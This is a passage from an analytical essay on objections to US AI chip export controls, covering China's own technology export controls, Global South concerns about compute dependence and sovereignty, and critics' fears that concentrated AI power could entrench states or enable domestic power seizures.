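| Grouping of countries by risk | Four groups | None |

The comparison makes it hard for Washington to object to extraterritorial controls in principle, but Cui's claim that China is more restrained is weaker. Counts of items and organisations are a poor measure of economic harm, because one indispensable item can matter more than hundreds of others. The content threshold is also evidence against the claim, since 0.1% is far below the usual American figures and a trace of Chinese rare earth could have brought a foreign product under Chinese law. Rush Doshi, an American China specialist, similarly argued that an equivalent US rule would require licences for every sale, anywhere, of a chip made with American technology.

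Cui answers that Chinese controls are "in principle, non-discriminatory", since they name no country, while US rules single out China. But Cui also records that in December 2024 China barred most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Later cases weaken the claim further. In January 2026, MOFCOM tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, citing the Japanese leader's remarks about Taiwan (MOFCOM 2026). In July, it listed 14 EU organisations, a day after the EU had sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia (MOFCOM 2026).

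The US had long maintained that its export controls were a national security matter and so not negotiable. In London in June 2025, it agreed to remove several restrictions, while China agreed to process export licences for metals. Cui thinks this was the first time the US had given ground on its controls in talks with China. Since the US was willing to trade the restrictions for metals, it probably did not consider the restrictions essential to its security, though it may have seen the metals as a greater security need.

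Cui also points to a proposal that Representative John Moolenaar sent to the Commerce Department in August 2025. It would have tied the limit on chip exports to what China could make itself, keeping American chips slightly better, and held China's total computing capacity below 10% of America's. Cui reads this as a plan to keep China dependent on US hardware. The 10% ceiling is set relative to American capacity, whereas a ceiling meant to prevent a particular danger would more naturally depend on what a given amount of compute can do. But one legislator's letter is not US policy. Cui mentions compute governance only briefly, describing controls built into chips as a hardware backdoor, a suspicion that Chinese authorities also raised about Nvidia's H20.

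### An engineer's reply to Amodei

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and Dario Amodei responded with an essay defending export controls. Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027, the United States might establish a lasting lead, and that if China did get them the two countries would compete as equals. An unnamed Chinese engineer wrote a rebuttal that readers shared widely. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translated it, along with comments from groups on the messaging service WeChat. Its reasoning runs as follows:

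1. DeepSeek's success was predictable. By 2024 or 2025 any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have followed the known path of cheaper training, larger models and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.
2. DeepSeek did this through efficient engineering. It made no fundamental discovery that others would have to steal or reinvent.
3. It did not need OpenAI's data either, because open papers, open code and shared methods would have taken it to the same place.
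4. AI is unlike nuclear weapons, whose development a state can block. It resembles energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, where countries compete over infrastructure.
5. Controls therefore delay Chinese teams in the short term, but capital markets, supply chains and alternative hardware defeat them in the long term.

The engineer concludes that the United States will not monopolise AI and that China will not be shut out.

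The first three premises could help Amodei's case. If the methods are public and engineering skill is widespread, computing power is one of the few remaining differences between developers, and a government can restrict it. The comparison with semiconductors is also awkward, because so few firms can make the most advanced chips. The fifth premise allows for a delay, which may be all that a defender of the controls wants. Even a temporary advantage would have been enough for Amodei's earlier proposal for a coalition of democracies.

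Events since then partly support both sides. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report from October, judged that the controls had so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals were finding workarounds and narrowing the gap. As the engineer predicted, China was not shut out, but the hardware limits have mattered for longer than the essay's tone suggested.

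Some of the WeChat comments address motive, which the rebuttal barely discusses. One engineer said that when Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang all called for restrictions on Chinese AI, the matter had become one of "picking sides". Another commenter told Amodei that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter". According to the Geopolitechs newsletter, many people in these WeChat groups thought Amodei was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts. The newsletter selected the comments from a few private chats, so they cannot show what Chinese engineers in general believe.

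The engineer's argument that the controls are futile undercuts the claim that they entrench American dominance over China. State media sometimes make both arguments at once. In *Targeting China's advanced chips is another step in the wrong direction*, a 2025 commentary for China's state broadcaster, Mei calls national security a "catch-all excuse" for policies meant "to exclude and dominate", and also says that the restrictions have set off a wave of Chinese breakthroughs. As evidence, Mei cites a doubling of China's chip exports between 2018 and 2024, but that figure covers chips of every kind and reveals little about advanced AI processors. Both arguments can be true only if the controls fail against China, which can afford to build its own industry, but still restrict smaller countries that cannot.

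### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports on security grounds. Exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths since April 2025, and still do, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a degree of control comparable to America's over AI chips. It suspended the wider controls of October 2025, including the 0.1% rule, that November after trade talks, as Chambers' *International Trade* (2026) records, and a year later extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, but its ban on exports for US military use remains, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of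 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. If bargaining over a control casts doubt on its security purpose, as Cui's account of the London talks suggests, the doubt applies to China's controls too.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register transfers at once. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The list also includes some chip design technologies.

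In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson told journalists why China was revising its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The spokesperson said that AI that writes malicious code could reach non-state groups and endanger "the common security of humanity" (translated), and that controls would help keep AI under human control. This safety rationale is purer than the one BIS gave in its rules of October 2022 and November 2026, which do not list loss of control among their stated reasons.

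The exemptions partly support the ministry's account. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces stays unrestricted, which makes sense if the worry is misuse, since the provider can still cut off a dangerous user. But open release would also qualify for near-automatic approval, which is harder to explain on safety grounds because nobody can recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) once a developer publishes them. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

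Commercial interest helps to explain the leniency. In July 2026, when the press reported that MOFCOM was discussing limits on the release of model weights, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium told the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing was weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models, their security risks, and the state's ability to stop valuable technology from leaving. Cheap, open models had won Chinese firms customers around the world, and Schaefer thought a permanent ban on exporting them would give up the most momentum China had ever gained.

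The proposed controls on solar technology are even harder for the ministry to defend. The same draft would restrict engineering know-how for polysilicon lines that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year, and the spokesperson justified this by citing uses in aerospace, defence and drones. If Washington had given that reason for controlling a factory process, MOFCOM would very likely have called it overstretching. The spokesperson also said that the controls targeted no country, yet promised easier technology transfers among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. That promise resembles the incentive for joining Amodei's coalition of democracies.

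### Insincerity, retaliation or a habit of states

Retaliation best explains China's export controls on metals. China acted within days of American tariffs in April 2025 and of the affiliates rule that September, and suspended the wider controls when relations improved. Cui traces the controls' legal basis to a Communist Party decision of 2019 and a law of 2020, so China did not improvise them. A report for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, with contributors from Peking and Tsinghua universities, similarly finds that China built its system in response to what it saw as American weaponisation of trade. The report describes the system's main aims as deterrence and coercion, with industrial policy secondary.

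The AI and solar proposals look more like the controls that states tend to impose when they hold a technological lead, as the United States did in the Cold War, than like a response to the United States, since no particular American measure explains them. The ministry itself defended them by saying that all major economies impose such controls.

It is harder to show that Chinese officials are insincere. Four days after publishing its own list, MOFCOM accused the United States of overstretching national security by barring Chinese AI from civilian agencies. That is a double standard unless the ministry can explain why its own restrictions are proportionate. It calls them precise and limited, but a US official would say the same of a performance threshold. Still, people can hold a double standard without noticing it, and Chinese officials may sincerely fear both American pressure and uncontrolled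 AI.

Given China's own conduct, its officials can no longer maintain that extraterritorial reach, or security restrictions on commercial technology, are wrong in themselves. Their factual claims are unaffected, because a Malaysian company that cannot obtain Nvidia chips is just as constrained whether or not Beijing licenses rare earths. Xiao's argument is also unaffected, and applies to both governments. China's conduct weakens the claim about motive most. MOFCOM put malicious code and polysilicon on the same list, which shows that one government can pursue safety and commercial advantage in a single measure. An American commercial benefit is therefore not enough to prove that a US security reason is false.

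## What do critics in the Global South object to?

Critics in the Global South object mainly to depending on a technology that others supply, regulate and can take away. Few of their countries are targets of US policy, but most, unlike China, cannot answer American chip controls with their own. The strength of the critics' objections depends partly on how unequally AI chips are spread around the world and how much of that inequality US rules cause.

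### Where the compute is

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where customers can rent AI chips from large cloud companies. They counted 187 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) in 39 countries, run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. They then checked which Nvidia chips each region offered and interviewed ten experts about the pattern. They treated the A100 and H100, released in 2020 and 2023, as the most relevant chips for training advanced models, and the V100, from 2017, as better suited to running finished ones.

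| Group | Best chips for rent | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Philippines, Qatar, all of Africa except South Africa |

Only 101 of the regions offered any of these chips, and 49 of those regions were in the United States or China. Nine regions had the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

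The groups are meant to show which governments can regulate AI through compute. A government in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model in its territory. One in the Compute South could decide which models run on local machines, but would have less influence over how developers build them. A poor country in the Compute Desert has little chance of doing either.

The study counted regions rather than chips, so a small cluster scored the same as a huge one. The experts thought counting chips would have made the American lead look larger. The study also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. It placed Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's best chips, in the Compute South, so a country's group is a poor guide to its importance to the industry.

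More countries have since acquired AI hardware. A 2025 follow-up found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. But most of the compute is still in very few places. The UN-commissioned *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else.

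The American share may still be growing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses an inventory of AI data centres, compiled from public evidence, to estimate that the United States had 67% of capacity in 2024 and would have 73% in 2030 on announced plans. Texas alone would have 12.1 gigawatts, almost five times as much as China. The inventory probably understates China's share, because it will miss facilities whose operators disclose little.

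Counting computing capacity by location also does not show who owns and runs the machines. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo may therefore be subject to American law as well as local law.

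US export controls explain why China has older chips, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, but not why Latin America and Africa do. The experts suggested other causes. New chips tend to reach North America first, cloud companies put their largest clusters near the developers who first wanted them, and customers elsewhere can usually send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance. The compute divide is therefore weak evidence that the controls entrench American dominance, but it does show how much would be at stake if Washington used the controls more widely.

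### A supplier who can withdraw access

Countries can lose access to US technology quickly, as India did in June 2026, though that case involved AI models and not chips. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended the models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The United States lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, DW reported.

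Indian technology leaders responded by calling for a "sovereign AI stack" (Bhushan, 2026, *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*). Proposals included a $5 billion fund and greater use of open-source models. Public agencies, banks and telecoms companies worried about what would happen to their services if the foreign models behind them became unavailable without warning, a risk that TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* calls "vendor dependence". After talks with Washington, the Indian government said that the United States would not abruptly deny India access, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

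Officials issued the order for safety reasons, fearing that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass the safeguards against malicious use. Yet nationality is a crude guide to that risk, since an American can jailbreak a model and an Indian bank is an unlikely attacker. Officials may have reasoned that US law would deter people at home. When access returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In safety research, alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Lutnick took this term for a technical property that anyone might want and tied it to one country's interests, which is close to what critics mean when they say safety language legitimates dominance.

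Chips are harder to take back than hosted models. If the United States stopped exports to India, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working, and operators would feel the loss later, when they needed more chips or replacements. Rented compute is more like a hosted model, because the provider can end access at once. The UN panel was referring to this vulnerability when it wrote of "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which it thought wider access to compute would reduce.

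Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes how governments in Southeast Asia must also decide whether to build on American or Chinese technology, while Washington expects them to prevent illegal diversion of chips. The November 2026 rule on rented compute added to the pressure on them.

### A say in what counts as safe

The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, has made the objection about exclusion most directly. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how to govern AI, and that discussions will be legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. The South Centre accepts that AI needs safety rules, and asks for a substantive role in setting "standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks".

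Uruguay made a similar argument at the United Nations on behalf of the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China. In May it said that measures restricting technology flows "risk widening the AI divide and must be carefully examined". This wording covers chip controls but doesn't mention chips or the United States. In July the Group of 77 endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and accountability, and said countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice. Because China takes part in the coalition, the coalition's statements are not wholly independent of the US–China rivalry, although Uruguay and most other members have their own reasons to want cheaper technology.

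The UN panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major AI governance discussions. A lack of compute may make this exclusion worse. Boxi Wu, one of the researchers behind the Compute North study, told TIME that control of infrastructure affects "norms around what is good, safe, and beneficial AI". This is awkward for supporters of compute governance, because if controlling compute is the best way to make AI safe, the countries without it have the least influence over what safety means.

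Exclusion can also make AI less safe. According to the UN panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of use. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use mobile money platforms and local languages that American testers never consider. UN India's *AI explained* points out that many developing countries cannot inspect or audit the systems they rely on. A defender of chip controls can accept all this, because testing models in Swahili does not require selling chips to a military rival. The objection is stronger against one state deciding alone which users and dangers matter.

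Some writers think developing countries have more influence than they use. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that they could help to govern catastrophic risks from AI by hosting important data centres, since land is cheaper in many of them. Xie and colleagues' forecasts support this only in a few places. Electricity use by AI data centres would grow about eightfold in Malaysia and almost tenfold in India between 2024 and 2030, but the ten largest national markets would still hold 93% of capacity.

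### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of chip controls have themselves compared them to nuclear non-proliferation. Haydn Belfield, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), called the US controls of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. He also proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with an international AI agency and a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI.

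The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Its other members renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. India has never signed, and has long called the treaty discriminatory because it lets five countries keep weapons that everyone else must give up. India can object to this unequal obligation and still accept that nuclear weapons endanger everyone.

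The same reasoning also challenges the safety rationale for chip controls. If advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify withholding chips, it is presumably dangerous in the United States too, yet export controls place no limit on the compute that American companies use at home. The controls are also harder to defend than the treaty because they lack its voluntary membership and the promises that the nuclear powers made in return. On the other hand, most countries may still buy advanced American chips, whereas the treaty bans most of its members from having nuclear weapons at all. But chips have far more civilian uses than warheads, so a country loses more when it is refused them.

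Defenders of the controls answer that an unfair restriction can still reduce risk. If each additional developer of powerful AI makes a catastrophe more likely, limiting their number helps, even if the choice of who may continue is arbitrary. This argument is strongest if the favoured developers are careful, but it doesn't explain why other countries should regard the arrangement as legitimate.

Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, begins with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and asks whether the Global South will own AI or "merely rent it". Dario Amodei had used the same offer as a model for rewarding countries that support a coalition of democracies. Eisenhower's programme can support both arguments, because sharing a technology on the supplier's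 terms spreads its benefits but leaves the supplier in charge.

### Cotton, oil and data

Other critics see a colonial pattern, in which poor regions supply raw materials and buy back finished goods. The essayist Oybek Khodjaev, writing from Uzbekistan, calls compute "the cotton of the 21st century" and says AI sovereignty is, for most of the world, "a legal fiction built on a material dependency". The comparison resonates in Central Asia, which grew cotton for Russian and later Soviet mills, but it is imperfect because the region exported cotton and has to import compute.

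The South Centre warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems "trained on their own national data", and wants governments to treat such data as a sovereign resource. Before the UN meeting in July 2026, two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called on governments to redress injustices in how AI is developing, according to Third World Network, an organisation based in Malaysia. In their statement, published by the African digital policy group CIPESA, they say the current course of AI innovation "is not working for the majority". The statement also calls for protection of collective privacy and for communities to look after their own non-personal data, CADE reports.

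Buying local infrastructure may still leave a country dependent on foreign companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the pursuit of sovereign AI with earlier struggles over sovereign oil. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. These products can give a country more control over its computing and data, but often they only change how it depends on the supplier.

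The safety rationale for chip controls does not cover the harms in this critique, such as the unpaid use of a country's data. Critics can fairly say that a list of dangers drawn up in rich countries leaves out dangers that matter elsewhere. But this is the weakest of the four objections as an argument against the controls, because the original dangers are no less real when others are added, and ending the controls would not give any country back its data.

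### What developing countries asked for

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. The series began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the change of name reflects a shift towards development and adoption. According to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration at the end of the summit, though other counts differ slightly.

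The declaration's seven themes included "democratising AI resources" and secure and trusted AI. The Indian state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported that the countries also "took note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged it without promising to follow it. The declaration needed American agreement, so it was unlikely to condemn American export controls, and its mild wording reveals little about how strongly other governments object to them.

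Developing countries were more specific at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Their requests differed in what they would require of the countries that hold most of the compute:

- The Group of 77 had asked in May for access to computing resources that is "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". In July it emphasised training, institutions and voluntary financing.
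- The South Centre wanted a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure, and mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology.
- The two civil-society networks proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would give researchers in developing countries access to public compute through a network of shared centres.
- Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reporting and multilingual testing, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

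Costa Rica's proposal is the most directly about safety, and it requires no chips. It suggests that a developing country can take AI risks seriously without accepting that restricting compute is the way to deal with them.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the official summary of the meeting includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The United States attended only at working level and stressed adoption and growth, according to Brookings. Without the backing of the country that hosts most of the compute, the UN process can organise training and raise some money, but it cannot guarantee anyone access to chips.

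### Would more chips solve the problem?

One reply to these critics is that other limits constrain most poor countries long before US rules do. Data centres need steady electricity, and *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that blackouts occur daily in much of West and Central Africa. Data centres also need capital. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that governments with high public debts have little room for costly AI industrial policies and could gain more by helping businesses use existing systems.

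Even cheap power may not help much. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a global price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Modest problems with finance, regulation or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, reliable power contracts and "geopolitical alignment with buyers".

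This is a good reply to anyone who blames the compute divide on export controls, but it does little to answer the objection about dependence, because a country that overcomes its shortages of money and power would then need chips that Washington can withhold. Lokshin's last condition is also political. If buyers prefer compute from countries aligned with their own, a neutral government may be at a disadvantage even where no export rule applies.

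A second reply is that American companies want to sell to these countries and so have strong reason to resist a cut-off. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for India as the summit ended. Commercial interest probably makes a permanent embargo on India unlikely. But the June order took effect despite Anthropic's large Indian business, and more sales also increase dependence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that American operators of foreign data centres give Washington a way to regulate chips that have already left the United States, which export controls alone do not.

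Countries can also look beyond the United States. China, India and the Gulf states are all widening the choice of suppliers, according to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026). But buyers of Chinese hardware become dependent on China. Its intelligence law may apply to data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, and Beijing has proposed its own export controls on AI technology. Buyers of Huawei's chips also risk trouble with the United States.

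Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, offer more independence, whoever makes them. The UN panel observes that their producers cannot revoke access and that sensitive data can stay in the country. Users still need chips to run the models, though. They can also remove the safeguards, so here the interest in independence conflicts with the safety rationale, whatever anyone's motives.

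### More American chips, or fewer

The critics disagree about the remedy. Some want better access to American technology. India's government sought assurances of continued supply, and the Group of 77 asked for fair access to compute. Others want to depend less on American technology. Indian technology leaders called for a domestic stack, and the South Centre promotes open-source AI partly to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". A government can buy American chips for a time while it builds alternatives, but it has to divide its money between the two.

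The critics also disagree about institutions. The Group of 77 considers the UN the most legitimate forum and wants governments at the centre of decisions, while the civil-society networks give more weight to communities and public facilities. McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's vision for AI entrenches the concentration that its scientific panel warned about.

Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the cases of India and the United Arab Emirates that full independence is beyond most countries, but adds that they need not therefore depend on the United States or China. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, similarly treats sovereignty as a capacity that a country builds up, which allows for degrees of dependence.

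If Washington lifted every restriction, critics who want access would have much of what they asked for. Those who want independence might be worse off, because cheap and plentiful American chips would make it harder for local or regional alternatives to find customers. They object mainly to how much of the world's AI runs on American technology, and the controls matter to them chiefly as a reminder of what that allows Washington to do.

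## Why do critics of concentrated power object to chip controls?

Critics of concentrated power object to anyone having decisive control over advanced AI, and would object as strongly if China or a single company had it. Governments in the Global South ask how to obtain American chips or how to do without them. These critics ask what the holder of most of the world's compute could do with it, at home as well as abroad. They argue as follows:

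1. Chip controls reduce the number of states and companies with enough compute to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.
2. Those that remain gain power over their rivals and also over their own citizens, because AI can do work for which rulers have always needed willing people.
3. Legislators, courts and voters would normally check such power, but they are less likely to do so when officials present it as protection against a catastrophe.

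If all of this is right, controls that make one kind of disaster less likely make another kind more likely.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

The United States and China already have most of the world's compute, and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). US controls on China therefore target the only other country with many frontier developers. If the controls worked perfectly, nearly all frontier developers would answer to one government. In practice, Chinese companies have kept competing, and the cost of data centres has probably done more than export rules to prevent companies elsewhere from developing frontier AI.

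Some proposals would reduce the number of frontier AI projects much further. One is Haydn Belfield's proposal for a US-led partnership of allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how such a partnership could use chips to absorb its competitors. Manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or exclusively. After training a frontier model on the chips, the partnership could pass them on to licensed users in member states. The paper openly calls this a concentration of power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

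### Power over other countries

A lead in compute is most worrying if it can become permanent. RAND contrasts two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one, rivals invest and imitate until the early lead disappears, as happened with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI lets the leader entrench its position.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through a version of the second view in which the leader never uses force. Today a large economy and a small one can grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. If AI could do all kinds of work, an economy could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay illustrates this with the formula:

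Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size of the economy. If one country starts out twice as large as another, it is three times as large as the other by the time it has doubled its output, and eleven times as large by the time it has grown tenfold.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. A leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter, but it and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought finds it a more convincing objection that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. The leader would have to block that copying, and Forethought thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on AI chips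 to outgrow authoritarian countries.

The essay describes its conclusions as tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. But it contains a warning for America's allies. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, though that may not be enough.

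### Power over citizens

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses seizures of power within a country. Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can withdraw their support. AI systems that obeyed the dictator could replace them. Automated armed forces would make coups easier for a similar reason, whether the plotters were foreign enemies, employees of the companies that built the systems, or leaders already in office.

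Dario Amodei supports chip controls but shares the critics' fear of concentrated power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", and that existing legal and constitutional protections are not fully equipped to counter it. One of his examples is a drone army that obeys unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse.

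This work implies that an American monopoly on compute would be much more dangerous if controlled by one project than if divided among several companies. Forethought expects competing American companies to spread their technology by selling it around the world, unless someone stops them. A small group that had taken over the US government could stop them. Export controls on China leave competition among American companies in place, whereas Belfield's partnership would eventually end most of it.

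The controls would still make an American coup more consequential, because foreign states would lack comparable AI to resist the new rulers. It is less clear that the controls make a coup more likely, because a China with equal compute would do little to protect Americans from their own government, and fear of China might even help a president claim emergency powers.

### Do safety arguments weaken the usual checks?

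Large concentrations of power do not always end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts disaster must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. The critics' claim about safety language is meant to explain this, but it is the least well supported part of their argument.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) offers some support. It argues that agencies like compute thresholds because they are easy to write into licences and to audit, and that the thresholds then replace the harder question of which uses of AI amount to weaponisation. It accepts that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research, but denies that this makes compute a good measure of danger. The substitution probably does make the controls harder to contest, because a legislator can argue about whether some use of AI is dangerous but will have little to say about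 a performance score of 4,800.

However, the clearest case of a missing check came in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed public comment for reasons of security, not safety. Safety arguments often lead to proposals for more checks, at least on companies. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government to be able to block a model that fails. He adds that the law must guard against political favouritism, conceding that a government could abuse this power too.

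### Warnings from supporters of compute governance

People who favour governing AI through compute raised many of these dangers early. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, warned in 2024 that compute governance could also "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that "some things are better ungoverned".

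Critics worry that measures showing officials who is computing what would threaten privacy. If cloud companies had to report their customers' large training runs, the reports could expose personal information or trade secrets. An international registry of AI chips would raise similar problems, and any central store of such information would attract spies and criminals. A leak could also show rivals how much computing power they would need to copy a model. If chips had switches for disabling them remotely, attackers could hijack those switches.

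Other dangers are political. Large companies might capture the regulator, bending its decisions to their own advantage, and officials would have more opportunities for corruption. Sastry and colleagues cite historical evidence that centralised power can suppress dissent and lead to poor economic decisions, and they propose five guardrails.

| Guardrail | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | Governing only industrial-scale AI compute; data-centre AI chips were roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022 |
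| Protect privacy | Checking the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of compute; perhaps, in future, hardware that reveals only whether a computation followed the rules |
| Restrict compute in advance only for very large harms | Relying on fines and other later penalties unless nobody could compensate for the damage |
| Review controls often | Asking at least once a year whether thresholds have become too loose or too strict |
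| Build in legal safeguards | Limits on what regulators may demand, public comment, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers |

US chip controls largely follow the first guardrail, since they concentrate on advanced data-centre chips. BIS has also revised its thresholds, but it acted too hastily in 2022 to meet the legal safeguards. Those safeguards are also limited, because courts, inspectors and comment periods in Washington give foreign governments no part in the decision. None of the five guardrails would reduce the concentration of compute itself, because they restrain the regulator and leave the largest clusters with the companies that already own them.

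### An industrial policy for dominant companies

The AI Now Institute thinks that favouring the largest AI companies is part of the policy. It argues that the idea of an arms race with China was once used mainly to resist regulation, but has more recently come to justify a broader industrial policy. Under this policy, public investment, subsidies and export controls advance the largest companies because their success supposedly serves the nation. In the institute's view, these companies gain government patronage and protection from regulation, and eventually become too strategically important for the state to let them fail.

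In this account, the Biden administration limited China's access to chips and, with some conditions, helped American companies build data centres. The Trump administration dropped conditions Biden had set and made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

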